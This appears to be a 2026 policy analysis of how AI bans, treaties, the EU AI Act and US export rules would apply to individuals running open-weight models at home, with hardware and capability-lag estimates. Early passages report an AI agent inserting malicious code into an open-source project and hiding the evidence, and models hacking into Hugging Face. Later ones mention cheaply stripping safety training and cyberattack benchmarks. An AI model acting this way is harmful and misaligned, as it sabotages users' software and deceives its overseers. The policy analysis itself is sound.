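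Current frontier models appear to have several of these traits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had begun improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A court might debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but as Reason points out, a model that automates research would be covered at any speed. OpenAI's models showed the hacking trait when they broke into Hugging Face. According to MacCarthy, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then hide the evidence.

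The sponsors' own words support Reason's reading. When they introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are abilities on the list.

Reason's claim is therefore well founded for the leading models, but not for AI in general. A program that reads X-rays or predicts the weather would normally have none of these traits. Small chatbots are uncertain cases, because even a weak model can produce a convincing lie if a user asks it to play a dishonest character. A literal reading of the deception trait could thus cover models far less capable than the leading ones. A narrower reading would count only deception that goes against the user's wishes.

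Neither sponsor appears to have replied to Reason directly, though their earlier statements partly address its criticism. They consider the abilities of existing models a reason to pass the bill, so they intend it to affect those models. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after changing it. But this doesn't resolve the objection that possessing an unchanged model would be illegal.

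The word "possess" would have very different effects on closed and open-weight models. People who use Claude through a website would lose only the service if Anthropic had to withdraw it, because they do not possess its weights. Anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 possesses that model, even if their computer is too slow to run it. A prosecutor could argue that GLM-5.3 has the hacking trait because it built a working attack on the Firefox browser in Epoch AI's experiment.

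The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Someone who downloaded a model to translate letters, with no idea that it could hack, would have a good defence. That defence would be weaker if they had read about the Firefox experiment and kept the file.

Legislators could protect people who already have a banned model by exempting existing copies. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban let owners keep weapons and large magazines made before it took effect. A similar exemption would be less useful for AI, because one lawful copy of a model can be used to make a million more. Congress would have to either make current owners delete their files or leave a permanent source of new copies.

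Even some people who want strong regulation oppose the bill. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* after the first announcement that the United States needs an AI agency and might need a temporary pause, perhaps for years. But he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

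The bill is unlikely to pass the current Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next one that would target only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. A narrower bill could avoid the problem with weak chatbots if it defined recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, the present bill uses the term once and does not define it.

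### Treaties that limit how many chips anyone may hold

The argument about a single project also counts against a ban in only one country. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would make little difference whether an American or a Chinese company built it. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would take effect without them.

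*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to build it safely. It starts from the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The paper adds that governments should consider how to respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%.

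The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the threshold in the state laws. Inspectors can't watch every computer, so the draft concentrates on chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility that international inspectors could monitor. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a lower limit in their book. They would make it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

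An H100 is about as fast as the later H200, which scores 15,832 TPP on the US export measure. Sixteen H100s total about 253,000 TPP, roughly 2% of the threshold in the November export rule. At their theoretical top speed on 16-bit numbers, they would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. So a group that wanted to train a prohibited model in secret would need either more chips, which are easier to detect, or a long time.

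A gaming PC with one RTX 5090 scores 6,704 TPP, so its owner could combine 37 of these cards without exceeding the limit of 16 H100s, or 18 without exceeding the limit of eight. Almost no individual owns that much hardware today. But if gaming cards became ten times faster, four of them would exceed the higher limit, and a treaty that kept its limit fixed would begin to affect enthusiasts.

The limit on chips would do less to prevent the training of smaller dangerous models. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^23 operations in about ten weeks, enough to train the hypothetical start-up's biology model. The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, so a government worried about biological weapons would still need other measures.

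A treaty binds governments, which would have to pass laws for everyone in their territory. Any company, university or hobbyist with a large enough cluster would have to put it under monitoring. The draft would also restrict research that could advance superintelligence, so it could bind a mathematician who owned no chips. Someone using an existing model at home would have no chips to declare, but could expect few models much stronger than that one to become available for download while the treaty lasted.

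The plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to it. In September President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Supporters of a treaty disagree because they think the first country to build superintelligence would lose control of it, and nobody else would be able to control it either. If both governments came to believe this, each would have a reason to stop but would still need proof that the other had stopped.

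## How capable a model an individual can run at home

Someone with a single gaming PC falls below almost every threshold proposed so far, whether it is measured in chips, money or training compute. Exempting such people is safe as long as home computers can run only fairly weak models. Supporters of rules for large firms and supporters of general bans therefore disagree partly on the technical question of which models fit on a home computer and how far those models trail the best ones.

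### How large a model fits

A computer can run a model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in its fast memory. Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, which is effectively its number of weights. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB. At 16 bits, it needs 54 GB. A model with one trillion parameters needs 500 GB even at 4 bits.

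The RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory. Epoch AI assumes that a 4-bit model takes 0.54 bytes per parameter in practice, and sets aside about 7 GB for the text the model is working on and 2 GB for supporting software. That leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. The 7 GB covers 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A model that reasons through 20,000 tokens would need about 16 GB for its text, which would lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters unless the software compressed that text.

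| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | RTX 5090s needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 850 GB | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB (published file: 1,560 GB) | 44 (published file: 49) |

Some expensive laptops have 128 GB of memory that the graphics processor can use, enough for a 4-bit model with about 200 billion parameters. They can hold larger models than a gaming card can, but they read their memory more slowly.

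### How fast it runs

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the computer has to read every weight the model uses. The top speed in tokens per second is therefore the computer's memory bandwidth (the gigabytes it can read per second) divided by the gigabytes it reads per token. An RTX 5090 can read about 1,790 GB a second, so a 13.5 GB model can write at most 133 tokens a second on it, and real speeds are lower.

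Measurements on a laptop fit this calculation. In *The LLM Time Machine*, jhammant ran several models at about 4 bits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. A 72-billion-parameter model generated 8 tokens a second, and a 27-billion-parameter model generated 22. In both cases the laptop was reading roughly 290 to 300 GB of weights a second, as expected if memory bandwidth sets the limit.

Most very large models reduce the data read for each token by dividing their weights into groups called experts and using only a few at a time. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or about 104 billion parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, that is 52 GB. This makes K3 faster, but the whole model must still be stored because the next token may need different experts. A person could leave most of the file on a solid-state drive, but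 if the drive reads 10 GB a second, each token would take about five seconds and a 10,000-token answer would take more than fourteen hours.

### What lower precision costs

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so storing a model at 4 bits means rounding every weight. Software reduces the rounding error by giving each small group of weights its own scale. Developers can also apply the rounding during training, so that the model learns to compensate for the error. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes training K3 this way.

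Nvidia (2026) made a version of K3 that stores some of the remaining high-precision parts in 8 bits. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 93.2% to 92.8%. Across six tests, three scores fell slightly and three rose. The chip maker AMD made a similar change, and the score on school mathematics fell from 96.8% to 96.4%. Neither comparison measures the loss from rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits, because most of K3's weights were already at 4 bits.

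Rounding K3's parameters to fewer bits can't make it practical to run at home. To fit on one RTX 5090, the model would have to use less than a tenth of a bit per parameter. Even a desktop with 512 GB of memory would allow only about 1.5 bits, and Epoch warns that such extreme rounding usually reduces quality a lot.

### From the best closed model to the best open-weight model

Home users depend on published weights, so the delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones matters to them. Epoch AI measures this delay with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which no model was clearly better. The delay averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model must score higher than the closed one.

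Epoch also compared the scores directly and found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure is therefore a generous estimate of how close open-weight models are.

Epoch AI previously estimated a delay of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The delay may have grown slightly in 2026, but the change is smaller than the difference between the results of Epoch's two counting methods.

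Other methods give a wider range of estimates. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the same index in August, equal to Fable 5's score in June. This suggests a delay of only about two months, though the index may have changed slightly in between.

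Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers concentrate on improving scores on public ones. The leading companies also have unreleased models, which Epoch can't score.

### From the frontier to one graphics card

Epoch last measured the delay for home users in August 2025. It drew a trend line through the scores of the best open-weight models that fit on a single top gaming card and compared it with the trend line for the best models of any kind. The average delay was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice exam), and 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

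These figures measure the delay behind frontier models, which already includes the wait for open weights, so adding that wait separately would count it twice. Epoch cautions that the delay in practice may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. At the end of October 2026, Epoch's research list, *Open-weight models*, contained no newer measurement for home hardware.

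Less systematic evidence from 2026 suggests that the delay has not grown. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that two models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, had reached the level of GPT-5. Google had released Gemma 4 31B just under eight months after GPT-5. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Alibaba's new 27-billion-parameter model scored one point below GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, which was released in March, so the home model was roughly five months behind. This estimate is weaker than Epoch's because it combines two comparisons made at different times.

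| What was compared | Date of measurement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Closed to open-weight, general ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Closed to open-weight, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Closed to open-weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Closed to open-weight, hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
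| Closed to open-weight, judging furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Closed to open-weight, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Frontier to one gaming card, general ability (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

### Kimi K3 and the best laptop-sized model

Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model yet when Moonshot AI published its weights in late July, though the company said it still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres. Nvidia tested its own version of the model on eight of its B300 chips. A user reported on Moonshot AI's download page that K3 generated 16.8 tokens a second for a single request on sixteen H200s.

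Almost nobody can run K3 at home, although anyone can download it. Holding the published file would take 49 RTX 5090s. At just under $2,500 each, the price Epoch gave in 2025, the cards alone would cost about $120,000. They would also exceed the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 16 H100s.

An individual can still use K3 through a host, though not privately. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, so the answer that would take fourteen hours with the model running from a drive at home costs about 15 cents.

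K3 trails the best models by more in hacking than its general scores suggest. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never built an attack that let it run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

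K3 did better in the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the company's long attack scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and K3 did the same a few months later.

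Qwen3.8 27B is much closer to what an individual can use. Alibaba released it in August 2026 under a licence that permits commercial use, and by November Willison was running it on a laptop. In August it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from the same family as Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the model a score of 20, because the company has since made the index much harder. The leading closed models score far higher on the revised index, so the August result made Qwen3.8 27B look closer to the frontier than it is on difficult work.

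### How distillation shortens the delay

Distillation can improve a small model quickly without making it bigger. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a model of the same size that scored 62%. It had trained this model on the outputs of R1, a reasoning model far too large for a home computer. By May 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer R1 scored 61%, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini eight months earlier. The distilled model's weights take up about 4 GB at 4 bits each.

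Few individuals could do much of this training themselves. One RTX 5090, running at its theoretical top speed on 16-bit numbers, would need more than seven years to perform 10^23 operations, the amount in the earlier example of a start-up's biology model. Home users mostly depend on a company or university to distil a model and publish the result, though they can do smaller fine-tuning jobs themselves, such as removing a model's refusals.

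Distillation passes on only what appears in the larger model's answers. The Decoder links K3's weak hacking results to the accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable 5. Fable 5 blocks cybersecurity tasks, so its answers would have taught another model little about hacking. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight models, and general benchmarks understate the delay for those skills. But Moonshot has not published enough about K3's training to confirm the explanation.

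The protection ends once a large open-weight model has the skill, because anyone with enough computing power can remove its refusals and distil the model into a smaller one.

### What the benchmarks miss

Small models have less room to store facts. Artificial Analysis found that the two home-sized models that reached GPT-5's overall level in April scored −42 and −45 on a test that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, while GPT-5 scored −10. The small models did better than GPT-5 in other areas, such as using software tools. A danger that depends on obscure knowledge, as some biological weapons might, could therefore reach home computers later than one that depends mainly on reasoning. A user could narrow the gap by letting the model search the internet or a collection of scientific papers.

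Small differences in scores can also mean large differences in practice. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%. Ellis, in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, warns against concluding that the home model is only 12% behind. Qwen failed twice as often as Opus. In a project of ten such tasks, if the chance of success on each were independent, Qwen would complete all ten about 8% of the time and Opus about 30%.

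Home computers are weakest on speed, which most benchmarks barely measure. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8 27B took an average of 28.8 minutes per task on a server generating 64 tokens a second. At the laptop's 22 tokens a second, the same task could take almost an hour and a half. The model generated 128 million tokens over the full set of tests, which would take the laptop 67 days. A company running 1,000 copies at the server's speed could finish in about half an hour.

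Data centres also get more work from each chip by handling many requests at once. When the K3 user sent 54 requests together to the sixteen H200s, total output rose from 16.8 to 147 tokens a second, because the chips could read each weight once and use it for several requests. A gaming card can do this too, but it has little spare memory for the text of the extra requests.

Running many copies of a weaker model helps if the user can tell which attempt worked. A model that succeeds one time in ten, as K3 did on the simulated network, has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. A company can run all twenty at once, but a home user would have to run them one after another, and on a real network the failures might alert the defenders.

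Slow home hardware protects against some kinds of attack more than others. On a home computer ten times as slow, each of GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks would have taken five to twenty days, by which time many people would have installed the fix. Someone planning a biological attack has no such deadline and could leave a slow model running for weeks.

### Which measurements would settle the question

The government tests of hacking described here used GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, none of which fits on a gaming card. The most useful new measurement would be to run Qwen3.8 27B, or its successor, through the same tests on one RTX 5090. The testers should remove its refusals, fine-tune it for the task as an attacker would, and give it a realistic time limit, such as a week. For biology, they could give one group of novices a model run at home and another only the internet, then compare how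 far each group gets with a harmless substitute for the dangerous work.

To predict when an ability will reach home computers, testers would need to record when a closed model, an open-weight model and a model that runs on one graphics card each first pass the same test. A composite score can't replace these records. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Qwen3.8 27B had already almost matched GLM-5.2 on the August index, but that doesn't show that it could get as far as GLM-5.2 in the simulated network attack.

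Existing figures allow only a rough estimate. If the lag in hacking ability matched Epoch's range of 6 to 12 months, a model running on one gaming card would match April's Mythos Preview at hacking between October 2026 and April 2027. Open-weight models have recently been about 1.5 times as far behind in hacking as in general ability. If the same is true of home-sized models, the range becomes January to October 2027. The later part of the range is more likely for long attacks, where small models have the most trouble. The estimate also assumes that companies keep publishing the weights of models this capable.

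## Would the rules reach a person running a model at home?

The state laws, the EU AI Act and current US export rules place no duty on someone who downloads a model and runs it privately at home. Some of the proposed bans would apply to that person, but they would be hard to enforce, because a government can pressure the companies that supply models but has no routine way to see what a home computer is running.

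Whether the rules apply to a person depends partly on what they do with the model. The examples here are five people who live in California and use AI only as a hobby. The laptop user runs Qwen3.8 27B on their own machine. The private fine-tuner trains the same model to stop refusing requests and keeps the result to themselves. The publisher also alters the model, but uploads the new weights to Hugging Face for anyone to download. The cloud renter pays for time on sixteen H200 chips to run Kimi K3, which is too big for a home computer. The chatbot user is a Canadian citizen who uses Claude on Anthropic's website. For the EU's rules, the same five people live in Paris.

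| Person | State laws | EU AI Act | US export rules | Proposed bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop user | No duty | No duty for personal use | No duty | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could make possession a crime |
| Private fine-tuner | No duty | No duty for personal use | No duty while the file stays in the country | The Act could also treat the fine-tuning as illegal development |
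| Publisher | No duty | Duties only after very large retraining | No duty if anyone may download and share the weights | The Act could apply, and MacCarthy's ban would make hosts refuse a model that failed its test |
| Cloud renter | No duty | No duty for personal use | No duty, though the cloud company may have to check some large customers | The Act could apply to the copy on the rented machines |
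| Chatbot user | No duty | No duty for personal use | No duty now, but lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 | No weights to possess, but the service could close |

All five remain subject to ordinary criminal law, whichever model they use.

The state laws are the simplest to apply. In principle an individual could be a frontier developer, since California's definition covers any person who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning counts towards that total, but the person must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves, which would take more than 7,000 years on a single RTX 5090. A hobbyist who adds an hour of training to an enormous downloaded model would therefore not qualify.

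### Personal use and fine-tuning in the EU

The EU AI Act calls anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority a deployer. Article 2(10) exempts individuals from a deployer's duties when they use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity". The exemption depends on the activity, not on where the computer is. If the laptop user started screening job applicants for paying clients from home, the exemption would no longer apply, and the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use.

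A different test applies to a person who alters a model and passes it on, because they are more than a user under the Act. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If they can't find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

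Hobbyists fall far below this line. Suppose a company trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens. The computing power needed to train a given model is proportional to the amount of text, so someone modifying the model would have to train it on more than 10 trillion tokens to become a provider. A hobbyist might use 10 million, a millionth as many. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 1.6 × 10^18 operations, which an RTX 5090 could perform in a little over an hour at its theoretical top speed.

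In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) objects that the most dangerous modifications are among the cheapest. In one experiment Gomes cites, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. No plausible compute threshold would catch this. A legislature could instead impose duties on anyone who removes a model's safeguards, but such a rule would apply to many individuals, including researchers who remove safeguards to test a model. The EU's test covers neither these researchers nor attackers who do the same thing.

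The publisher is also protected because the Act's duties for providers apply only to models placed on the market, which means supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A hobbyist who uploads a file for fun probably isn't doing that. It is less clear whether someone who uses the upload to advertise a consulting business is. A person who sells an altered model could also face claims under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

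### Published weights in US export law

Export rules treat the five people differently because they have long exempted published material. Under the current text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the rules do not cover software or technology that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website open to everyone is enough. An American developer can therefore publish weights without an export licence, even though people in China will download them.

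The laptop user has a further reason not to worry, because downloading Qwen, a Chinese model, in California is an import, and export rules control what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. The private fine-tuner's file is unpublished, so the exemption doesn't cover it. Keeping it at home involves no export, but sending it to a friend in Iran or North Korea could require a licence.

The exemption can also depend on a model's release terms. Some companies let anyone download their weights but forbid certain users to have them or restrict redistribution. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) warned that whether an open-weight model counted as published would depend on its licence. The exemption might therefore cover one model but not another that is just as easy to download.

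The United States has created an export control specifically for weights only once. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added ECCN 4E091 to the export control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send those weights abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified this partly by the danger of theft, since a thief can copy weights anywhere in the world instantly. The rule required no licence for open-weight models, in keeping with the bureau's general practice, and placed no new limits on using a closed model through an app or programming interface, so it would not have stopped any of the five people.

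The control also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Each strong new open-weight release would therefore have exempted more closed models. This made sense because restricting a model achieves little once people can download a better one for free.

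The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, but did not formally do so until 19 November 2026, in the same document that introduced the new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster confirms that the repeal deleted ECCN 4E091, so no entry on the control list now names model weights.

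Neither rule would have restricted the cloud renter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* includes a warning to cloud companies about certain foreign customers who wanted help training a model covered by ECCN 4E091, but running a finished model is not training. The November rule concerns data centres that provide far more computing power than sixteen H200s to companies from China and other listed countries, and the renter is not a company.

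The Canadian chatbot user is the only one of the five whom US export controls have actually cut off. In a June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated any foreign person's use of a closed model as requiring a licence. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, so to control a model as technology, Commerce would normally have to name that item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter never did. The department later withdrew the letter, but it could still write a more regular control. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category on the control list for newly sensitive items, which would tell all developers where the limits are.

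### How the exemption could change

Commerce wrote the exemption for published material and could narrow it. The exemption, in section 734.7, already leaves out some published encryption software. It also leaves out files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame, whether an individual or a company posts them.

If Commerce added an exception for the weights of models with dangerous abilities, the publisher might need a licence before uploading an altered copy to Hugging Face. The laptop user and the private fine-tuner still wouldn't need one. Such a rule could face a constitutional challenge because it is unclear whether weights are speech, as Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

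The Commerce Department might also send a developer a private letter before the developer publishes a model, while the weights are still subject to the export rules. The developer could then argue that posting the weights made them "published" and ended the department's authority. No court appears to have decided whether that argument is correct.

The administration has shown little interest in controlling American open-weight models. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the government opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). On Chinese models, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the dispute in summer 2026 that sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reported.

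Sanctions could reach individuals more directly than most of the measures under discussion, because they generally bind every American. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot AI, it would become illegal for a hobbyist, as well as for Airbnb, to pay the company to use Kimi K3. It is less clear whether sanctions would bar people from downloading the free weights, because Congress exempted "informational materials" from the main sanctions law and no court seems to have ruled on whether weights qualify.

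The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the proposed ban most likely to bind people at home, because it would forbid possessing a system with any of its listed traits. The draft treaty on superintelligence would affect only the cloud renter, whose chips would have to be in a monitored facility if they were part of a larger cluster. The House chairmen's plan to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts would affect none of the five users, since they use AI as a hobby.

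### Hosts, clouds, app stores and businesses

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only "at the right chokepoints", meaning places where many people depend on a few suppliers. Several chokepoints remain after publication, and controls at some would inconvenience a person running a model at home more than controls at others.

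Download sites are the most obvious target for enforcement. Hugging Face is based in New York, so an American court or agency could order it to remove a model. Most people would then need another source, such as a Chinese site, a file-sharing network or a friend with a copy. Smaller files are easier to get this way. On a connection of 100 megabits a second, Kimi K3's 1,560 GB would take about 35 hours to download, while Qwen3.8 27B's 13.5 GB at 4 bits would take 18 minutes and fit on a cheap USB stick. Removing a model from the main sites is therefore least effective for models people can run at home.

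A government could instead let hosts keep dangerous models but require them to check who downloads them. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to identify their customers, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful and do little about misuse inside the country. The check would also fail once one approved person shared the file. Checks would work better if the host released the model only to a few hundred organisations with something to lose, but the model would then no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

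Cloud companies have more leverage over the largest models, because almost nobody can run those anywhere else. If the government ordered American cloud companies to stop selling access to Kimi K3, compliance would be easy to check, since they advertise their services. It would be harder to stop a customer from renting servers and uploading the weights, because cloud companies do not normally read customers' files, to protect their privacy. The customer could also switch to a cloud company in another country.

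Controls on app stores would mainly affect phones. Apple could remove every app that runs models on an iPhone, and most users would have no easy way around it. On a personal computer, people install programs such as Ollama and LM Studio straight from the web. These programs run any compatible model, so banning them would also stop people from using harmless models.

Businesses are the easiest users to reach because they sign contracts, keep records, hire auditors and employ people who may report them. A bank that ran a forbidden model would risk its licence to save some money on software. A government could probably get most large companies to drop a named model within months. But this would not affect someone running the model on a laptop or, as Amodei pointed out, stop an attacker.

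Governments can control access earliest by regulating developers before they publish a model's weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep weights open for most models and closed for the most dangerous tier. Keeping weights closed is in practice the strongest control available, but it works only on developers within a government's reach. The model in the examples that is small enough to run at home comes from Alibaba, a Chinese company.

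### Why copies stay out of reach

Suppose 100,000 people download a model before a government bans it, and 99% of them delete it. The remaining 1,000 copies work as well as before, and any one of them can be used to replace the deleted copies within days. The ban has some value because it makes the model harder to find for people who hear about it later, but it does not eliminate the model.

A threat to restrict models can increase the number of copies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises countries that rely on open-weight models to treat the availability of any one of them as "a policy variable". It recommends keeping lawfully obtained weights, and the computers to run them, instead of counting on a download site to keep offering them. The advice would be equally sensible for a hobbyist who has room to store the weights.

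Police can find illegal images partly by comparing files with a database of hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Identical files produce the same hash. This would work poorly for model weights, because rounding them from 16 bits to 4 or fine-tuning them for a few minutes changes the hash. Some developers hide more durable fingerprints in their models, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds these harder to sustain in open-weight models than in models that a developer hosts. An investigator would also need access to the model or its answers to look for a fingerprint.

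The same framework describes less direct methods. Developers can watch for abuse of similar models they host, which may suggest how people are using downloaded ones. They can also monitor altered versions on public sites, which would reveal the publisher in the earlier example but not the private fine-tuner.

Police would normally have to search a computer to find a private copy of a model. In the United States, that usually requires a warrant, and getting one requires evidence that points to a particular person. Running a model is hard to detect from outside because it needs no internet connection and its power use looks ordinary. An RTX 5090 graphics card draws up to 575 watts whether its owner is generating text or playing a game. Police would most likely discover a forbidden model while investigating something else, such as a fraud. A possession offence might then add to the sentence,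 but it would rarely have prevented the crime.

Gomes proposes governing the hardware instead. Future chips could contain secure components that verify what software is running and limit unapproved jobs. This is one of the few ideas that could reach a model running at home. Gomes acknowledges problems with civil liberties and with older hardware already in use. Millions of existing gaming cards lack such components and will keep working for years. To find small models this way, a government would also need the chips to inspect ordinary personal computing, a much greater intrusion than anything in the laws and bills on frontier developers.

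### What happened when the United States controlled encryption

The encryption controls of the 1990s, which required a licence to export strong encryption software, tested export rules on a file that people can copy. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

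Companies obeyed the law far more. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with 128-bit keys to Americans and a weaker one with 40-bit keys to most foreigners. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher did this in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. For several years, foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get a free program that the government had failed to contain, while ordinary shoppers abroad used a commercial product whose encryption was weak because its maker had followed the law.

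President Clinton moved control of most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, and the government dropped most of the licensing requirements in January 2000. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), a guide for American universities, describes an exemption for published software that still excluded controlled encryption. A narrower exclusion remains today.

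The policy also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and attackers could trick browsers into using them. Export-grade encryption is a good example of controlling too much. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* places the June 2026 action against Anthropic in a long history of officials trying to avoid controlling either too little or too much.

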